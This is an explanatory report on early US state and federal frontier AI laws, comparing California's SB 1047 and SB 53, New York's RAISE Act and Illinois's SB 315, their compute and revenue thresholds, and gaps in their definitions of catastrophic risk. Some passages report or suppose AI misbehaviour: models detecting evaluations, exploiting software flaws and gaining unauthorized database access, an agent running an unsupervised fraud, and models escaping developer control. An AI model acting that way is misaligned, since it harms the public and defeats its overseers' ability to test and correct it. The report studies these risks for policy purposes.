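# Early US state and federal laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and whether they can grow to meet more serious risks

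## What are frontier AI laws, and which ones exist?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They address catastrophic risk, a statutory term for the risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Three states have enacted such a law: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force. Congress has not enacted a comparable law, although members have circulated drafts and introduced bills.

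### Which models and which companies

All three state laws apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total is a rough measure of the size of a training run. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach the threshold. Few companies can pay for computing on that scale. When New York's legislature passed its bill, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), by the government-affairs firm MultiState, listed the developers the bill was aimed at as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

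California's legislature explained this narrow reach in the findings at the start of its statute, which the bill-tracking service GovBuddy reprints in *SB 53*. The legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as their concerns. They wanted early warning of serious harm from "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The major developers had begun to publish documents on how they manage such risks, but the legislators found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislators also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

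### How they differ from other AI laws

Most American AI legislation deals with issues other than catastrophic risk. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Laws against algorithmic bias forbid unfair treatment in decisions such as hiring or lending, and privacy laws restrict what companies may do with personal data. Other laws protect children who use chatbots, and some address deepfakes (realistic forged images, video or sound). A federal bill that the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue people who knowingly make or distribute them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

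Frontier AI statutes put duties on the developers who make the models, whereas bills against algorithmic discrimination typically bind any organization that uses an AI tool, such as a bank, hospital or employer. MultiState (2025) described SB 53, the California law, as unusual because it binds "developers" and not "deployers", the businesses that use the models to deal with customers.

Frontier AI laws also address a different kind of harm. A lender whose software turned away thousands of qualified applicants because of their race might well break a discrimination law, but it would not create a catastrophic risk as the statutes define it. The definition covers only certain causes of disaster, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human supervises, or a model that evades its developer's control.

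Lawmakers also have less evidence about catastrophic risks. A court can examine a rejected loan application, but lawmakers have to judge most catastrophic risks before there is a disaster to study. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench ineffective policy and acting too late may leave the public exposed. The paper describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can draw on. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write the state report behind SB 53, so this is a sympathetic interpretation. Some evidence has emerged anyway. According to the paper, models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

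### How a bill becomes law, or fails to

A bill usually becomes state law when both chambers of the legislature pass it and the governor signs it. SB 53 took a little under nine months. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025, the Senate passed it on May 28, the Assembly passed it on September 12, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*.

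A veto is a governor's refusal of a bill, and it stops the bill unless the legislature gathers enough votes to override it. The governor cannot edit a bill or approve it on conditions, according to *Chapter Amendment vs Veto in New York*, from the New York legal blog willstrustsestates.info.

New York's politicians get around this with a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill in its next session to change the first. According to New York Focus's *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024), the governor, the legislative leaders, their staff and the sponsor privately rework in December what a legislature of 213 members passed in June. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany, in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), knew of nothing that makes the agreement legally binding,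 though MultiState notes that no legislature has yet gone back on one. Governor Kathy Hochul has used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven, more than any predecessor.

The RAISE Act, New York's frontier law, went through this process. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Hochul signed it on December 19 with a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The second bill followed on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole December text and replaced it with a new one, much of it word for word the same as California's. Descriptions of the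 RAISE Act from 2025 refer to the earlier, stricter text.

The difference between a statute and an executive order matters at the federal level. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies under them. It needs no legislative vote, and a successor can revoke it. It can impose duties on private companies only as far as existing law allows.

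### What exists in December 2026

| Date | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | SB 1047, California | Vetoed |
| September 29, 2025 | SB 53, California | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| December 19, 2025; replaced March 27, 2026 | RAISE Act, New York | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, US House | Discussion draft |
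| July 6, 2026 | SB 315, Illinois | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with its main duties a year later |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), US House | Bill, not enacted |
| September 2026 | Draft under negotiation, US Senate | Proposal, not enacted |

SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties as well as disclosure requirements. After vetoing it, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a framework for regulating frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 grew out of the group's report.

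Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027, but companies do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor under Illinois law until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm argues that the three states have together set a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models in all three and across the country. That seems right for the duties the three laws share. But until the New York and Illinois laws take effect, all experience with such laws comes from less than twelve months in California, whose agencies do not owe their first public reports on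 incidents and whistleblowers until January 2027.

Congress has considered many AI bills but has not enacted a frontier AI law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September, some meant to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Few of them resemble the state laws. The closest include the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce it) from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers subjects from workforce training to international standards and includes duties for frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also preempt state laws, meaning federal law would override them, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan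 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, wrote that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI.

The November elections have not changed that position, but they may. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) treats a federal standard as possible in the new Congress. If the present Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before it ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

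Governors have cited the gap in federal law as a reason to act themselves. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as filling that gap. Pritzker was more blunt at the July signing of Illinois's law, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and blaming special interests for their failure to do so, the Daily Herald reported.

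### Four tools

A law on frontier AI can use four tools, and much of the debate over these statutes is about which ones legislatures should use.

Disclosure means a company must give information to the public or the state. SB 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

Outside checking means someone other than the company examines what it has done. Illinois will require a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer.

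Binding safety standards require or forbid certain conduct, regardless of what a company has disclosed. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned a developer from releasing a model it had determined posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState summarized as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The replacement text does not include this ban.

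The power to stop a model lets a public authority halt its release or shut it down. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Some provisions do not fit under one heading. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million if it does not. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. It can obey the law by covering the required topics and committing to little, as long as it does what it committed to. The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a related limit. The auditor reports on whether the developer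 has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, and on the quality of its internal controls, but does not have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must list only the company's names and addresses, its principal owners and three people for the regulator to contact. The requirement resembles a license, but this provision lets the state act only when a developer fails to meet these conditions, not because its model is dangerous.

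All three enacted laws rely on disclosure, and Illinois adds meaningful outside checking. None of them sets the state's own safety standard or lets an official halt a model because it is dangerous. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding ones failed to gain support, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, became law. California is the clearest example because the same senator wrote both the bill that failed and the one that passed.

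## Why did California reject safety duties in 2024 and enact disclosure duties in 2025?

Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing a catastrophe, and the state would have enforced that duty. His second, SB 53, requires them to publish how they manage that risk and to follow what they publish. Between the two bills, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and experts he had convened set out principles based on disclosure and outside checks. The legislature then removed most of the outside checks from SB 53.

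### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August, according to the version history in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune (further train) a covered model. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds each year, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

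The 2024 bill covered harms similar to those in the later laws. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final clause covered other harms of comparable severity.

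The bill's main duty was reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, which required a developer to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in its position. An earlier version had set a higher standard, requiring a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, as the law firm Foley described it. The softer wording meant that developers did not have to prove a model safe or prevent every harm, a point thezvi made in the bill's favor in *Guide to SB 1047*. Negligence law already binds AI companies, so the bill mainly added specific steps that a developer had to take before anyone was hurt, and let the state enforce them.

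Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify tests for critical harm, describe when the developer would shut the model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full text on request. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. Newsom returned to this idea in 2026.

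Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. The bill's strongest provision would have prohibited releasing the model, or using it even inside the company, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

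Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from January 2026. Amendments proposed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier version, would have started these audits in 2028, so the bill became stricter on this point. A senior executive would have signed a yearly statement of compliance, and the company would have reported safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have approved the state's regulations.

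The Attorney General could have sued for damages or asked a court to order a company to act or to stop. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated risks, and how its protocol compared with its rivals' protocols.

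### The arguments over the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because they worried it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the Chamber of Commerce and other organizations urged a veto.

The best argument against the bill was that it relied on science that had not yet developed. A developer would have had to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable", and a court might later have disagreed, but there was no settled way to measure the risk. A legal duty to test carefully also means less without agreement on what a careful test is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto, confirmed this weakness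 when it described methods for evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc".

Open models raised a separate difficulty because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the duty of care extended to unmodified copies, copies that others had combined with their own software and some copies that others had fine-tuned. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with them. This could well have discouraged some releases of open models, which are valuable for research and competition. But because nobody can undo such a release, it is also the kind that most needs a check beforehand.

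The objections about cost and capture are weaker. A startup training its own model owed almost nothing under the bill until it spent $100 million on computing. Heavy compliance costs can protect large firms from smaller rivals, but companies don't usually oppose laws that shield them from competition, and three of the largest developers opposed this one. The comparison with rivals' protocols might have let the leading companies define what counted as reasonable. However, only one of the board's nine members would have come from the AI industry, and no member could hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

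Supporters of safety duties argued that if AI could cause a large enough harm, precautions had to come before release. The threat of a lawsuit deters carelessness when a company can pay for the damage it does, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and no judgment would undo one. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, but noted that experts disagree about how likely it is. So the dispute was mainly about whether a state should demand precautions before it knows which ones work.

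### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom objected to the bill's design but sided with its supporters on much of this. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, accepted that a California-only law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

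One of Newsom's objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. This objection cannot have been decisive by itself. The natural remedy is to cover more models, but exactly a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies. By then the objection had gained some support from DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released a few months after the veto, which showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had cited DeepSeek in making the same objection to SB 53. The objection may apply less strongly to a disclosure law, because the public may expect less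 safety from one and so take less false comfort from it.

Newsom also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Regulating models by use is sensible for lending or medical software but poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because a general-purpose model that can help with a weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window. SB 53 does not sort models by use either.

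Newsom's better argument was about evidence. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities were actually developing, and he pointed to federal work on safety guidance that was still under way. He also wanted a law that could adapt, but SB 1047 was more adaptable than he acknowledged. It required yearly updates to its computing thresholds and audit rules, whereas SB 53 leaves every change of threshold to the legislature. The concern about evidence does separate the two bills, because a state can require a company to disclose its tests without first deciding which tests are good enough, but it can't fairly punish a company for taking an unreasonable risk until someone can say what level of risk is reasonable.

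Newsom also opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He did not mention the companies' opposition to the bill, so the message doesn't show how much it influenced his decision. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had all campaigned for the bill, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

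### The California Report and "trust but verify"

Newsom asked three scholars to lead the study he had said was missing: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final report on June 17.

By then the evidence had changed. Bommasani and colleagues recorded that OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Some models could often detect that they were being evaluated, so tests might understate the danger. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that the opportunity to set rules might not last, and that if the most worried analysts were right,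 the harm from inaction would be extremely high.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy took no position on any bill. Its principle was "trust but verify". The state should draw on developers' knowledge of their own models, because nobody else knows as much, but should make sure that outsiders can check what developers claim. The report supported published safety information, legal protection for independent researchers who test models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Developers were disclosing little in 2024, when an index of 14 major developers gave them an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use.

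To support the principle, the experts cited the early internet's weak security as an example of a design flaw that became permanent. Researchers had warned about it in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses stayed in the network.

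When only tobacco and oil companies held the evidence that their products were harmful, they played it down. Cigarette makers confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but publicly cast doubt on them. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one mild sentence on each packet, and weaker federal regulation then preempted state efforts to do more. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as uncertain. The experts argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers this knowledge decades earlier.

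Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already publish far more about risk than tobacco or oil companies did. The authors agreed that the motives might differ, but the comparison requires only that a company knows more than the public and has money at stake, as AI developers do.

The report's success stories are binding standards, which go further than disclosure. Regulators review pesticides and fine people who misuse them. Building codes set the height of a stair. The federal government began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968, nearly a decade after Volvo introduced the modern design. The report praises the building code while calling it "extremely prescriptive", and it says transparency alone is insufficient. Read as a whole, the history supports starting with disclosure and then going further. In the report's view, society has only a fraction of the time it took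 to adopt seat belts.

### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, 2025, before the experts had finished, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener rewrote the bill on July 8 to carry out their recommendations. The new version required any company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the company had to explain why it was going ahead. It also had to publish its assessments of the risks from internal use. The Attorney General could redefine by regulation which developers the law covered.

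The Assembly's privacy committee mostly strengthened this text on July 16. Its July analysis describes amendments requiring yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Companies would also have to report imminent dangers within 24 hours and disclose whether they could shut a model down, though they would not be required to have that ability. The committee also exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

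Further amendments followed on September 2 and September 5, the second set on the Assembly floor. They changed the bill so much that it had to go back to the committee. At the September 11 hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the bill had been "substantially amended" since July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's September analysis lists the changes and describes them as an effort to address opponents' concerns.

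Some of the changes reduced outside control. Legislators deleted the audits and took away the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. They told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations to the legislature. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Other amendments reduced the number of companies and events the law would reach. The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Frontier developers below that level did not have to publish a safety framework and needed only basic reports on new models, but they still had to report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. In July, any theft of a model's weights had counted as a critical safety incident, but by September it counted only if it led to death or injury. The July text had also treated help with a cyberattack as a dangerous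 capability, while the September text covered only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. One amendment broadened the law by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that made a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

Legislators also dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of internal use. Companies would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Legislators removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including the auditors and outside testers whom companies hire to look for dangerous behavior. They also excused false statements that a company had made reasonably and in good faith.

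Several of these changes departed from the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party assessment essential and cautioned against generic thresholds based on a company's characteristics and against relying on training computation alone. As enacted, SB 53 uses a computation threshold to define the models and a revenue threshold to define the companies with the heaviest duties, and it does not require outside assessment.

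The trade groups still refused to support the bill without further amendments. They wanted better protection for trade secrets, 60 days to correct violations, and a focus on the danger of the model instead of the size of the company. Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter reproduced in the committee's analysis, the company contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did. It made a stronger argument that, without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety work and say less about it, and that a legal duty would make this harder. That is a good reason to prefer SB 53 to no law, but the law still began close to existing practice.

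Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. The committee's explanation is consistent with this but does not show which company or group obtained which change. The Assembly passed the final version 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted the amendments 29 to 8 on September 13 (California State Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2025).

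The audit requirement shows how quickly what is politically possible can change. California's legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. Ten months later, Illinois enacted a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2028.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Survived, with a different money test |
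| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Survived |
| Written safety document | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer describes its own approach and must follow it | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risks of critical safety incidents | Weakened |
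| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Updating the threshold | By yearly regulation | By recommendation to the legislature | Weakened |
| Ban on release or use at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No | Dropped |
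| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No | Dropped |

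## Which models, companies and harms do the laws cover?

A company has duties under the three state laws only if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Most of those duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Nearly all the duties concern catastrophic risk. The three states use almost the same definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted when Illinois enacted its law, so a reading of California's text mostly holds for the other two.

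### The computing threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to foundation models, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many kinds of task. This definition could exclude some dangerous systems. For example, a model trained only on genetic sequences and built only to design proteins would probably not count, however much computing power its developer used.

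The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Coverage can begin before a model reaches the threshold, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run intended to use that much computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that the first model above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

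Many developers do not publish their totals, so outsiders estimate them with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The table applies this rule to two invented models and to Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in *Kimi K2* (2025).

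| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, larger | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Invented model, smaller | 300 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

### Where the estimate fails

Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25, which is just under the threshold and about 31 times too high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise counts only the parameters in use. It leaves out the calculations that relate tokens to one another, which made up about 2% of the total, and any repeated calculations. The statutes have no rule on whether repeated calculations count, so a developer close to the threshold might argue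 that its model was on either side.

Reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately because the model writes many attempts at each problem, and both writing them and training on them take computing power. By the method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each token of those attempts takes about ten operations per parameter instead of six: two to write it, two to check it against a reference copy of the model, and six to train on it. The smaller invented model in the table would cross the threshold if its developer then trained it on about 24 trillion tokens of its own attempts. Those operations count under the law, but an outsider who knew only the size of the original training run would miss them.

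Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is harder to fit into the laws' count of computing power. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) pointed out that distillation separates what a model can do from the computing power used in its own training. The statutes count computing power used to change "a preceding foundation model". A larger model that only supplies training material is not being changed, so the computing power used to train it probably does not count. American companies already use other developers' models this way. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

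The threshold does not count computation done when a model is used. A model can often give better answers by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a model that works this way. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a developer can still make a model considerably more capable after training without changing its legal status.

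Most of a company's research computing may also fall outside the count, because the statutes count only the training of the model itself and later changes to it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that, at several developers, the runs that produced released models made up less than half of this spending. The rest went on work such as experiments.

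### The revenue test

The $500 million test applies to the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. A large parent corporation's revenue therefore counts toward a small laboratory's total, but a rich minority investor's does not.

Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, the heavier duties apply to a fast-growing company only after a delay. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not take on those duties until January 2028, although it might have released several frontier models by then.

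### What makes a risk catastrophic

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of a certain size, in a single incident, by one of three routes. A risk has to meet all of these conditions. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the amount of harm and the routes as though any one were enough, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

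The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. These thresholds are not especially high for a law about catastrophes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites a 2011 federal assessment that treated an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses. The assessment's highest threshold was $1.4 billion. The size requirement therefore excludes fewer harms than the other conditions do.

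The statutes list these routes:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list has a large gap for some attacks that humans direct. Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a power grid and directs every step. The cyberattack clause does not apply, because the attack has human oversight, and the clause on expert help covers only the four kinds of weapon. If the criminal left the model to run the same attack alone, it could count as a catastrophic risk under the law. This distinction is hard to defend on public safety grounds, since the damage would be the same and a skilled human might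 well make the attack more dangerous.

The definition is otherwise broad. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so even a model that the company has never released can pose a catastrophic risk under the definition. It also covers risks that have not yet led to any harm. California's whistleblower rules extend the definition to every foundation model, so a protected employee of a frontier developer can also report dangers from its smaller models.

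The definition also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The federal exception could matter a great deal for military and intelligence work, because it removes all lawful federal use from the state laws, however dangerous that use is.

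### Three cases

**Help with a pathogen.** A person with little training asks a model how to grow and spread a dangerous virus, and the model helps them get past the mistakes that would have stopped them. The statutes cover this case most clearly. The clause on weapons applies even if a human does all the physical work, because it has no condition about oversight. The risk counts as catastrophic if the release could seriously injure more than 50 people and the developer could have foreseen it.

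A developer's best defense would be the exception for public information. Much of what the model explained might be in scientific papers, but a model can also answer questions and diagnose a failed experiment. The statutes leave open whether a model's advice is "substantially similar" to information scattered across the literature, and this could decide many real cases. The information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model would have given the same help.

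**Many small harms.** Suppose that an AI agent runs a fraud without supervision and takes $3,000 from each of 400,000 people. The total is $1.2 billion, and theft by false pretense is on the list. Whether the laws cover the fraud then depends on whether it counts as one incident or 400,000. The statutes do not define "incident", and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that SB 53 has no rule for adding related harms together. A court could reasonably treat one continuous scheme as one incident, and California's legislature said that its act "shall be liberally construed". But the developer judges first, when it decides which risks to assess, and it has less work to do if it reads the word narrowly.

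Other harms that build up across a population clearly fall outside the laws. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Even if conversations with ChatGPT contributed to more than 50 deaths, the deaths would not come from a single incident, and the laws don't list unhealthy conversations as a route to harm. A law can handle at least some accumulated harm. European rules, for example, require financial firms to group computer failures that have the same cause. It may still be reasonable to leave psychological harm to laws on chatbots and consumer protection. But a fraud or a wave of cyberattacks by copies of one model is the kind of event legislators had in mind, and a rule on grouping would remove the doubt about whether it counts as a single incident.

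**Gradual loss of human control.** A developer could let its models take over more and more of its research, first writing the code, then choosing the experiments, and eventually training their successors. Staff would approve every step, but after two years nobody at the company could follow the work well enough to correct it. No model would have evaded control, because people handed it over. There would have been no single incident, and nobody would yet have suffered an injury or a loss.

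The definition covers only the final stage of this case. If the arrangement made it foreseeable that a later model would escape control and cause a disaster, the developer would have to treat that disaster as a catastrophic risk, but would not have to treat the loss of understanding as a harm in itself. This is a serious weakness, because the years before the disaster are when someone could still act to prevent it.

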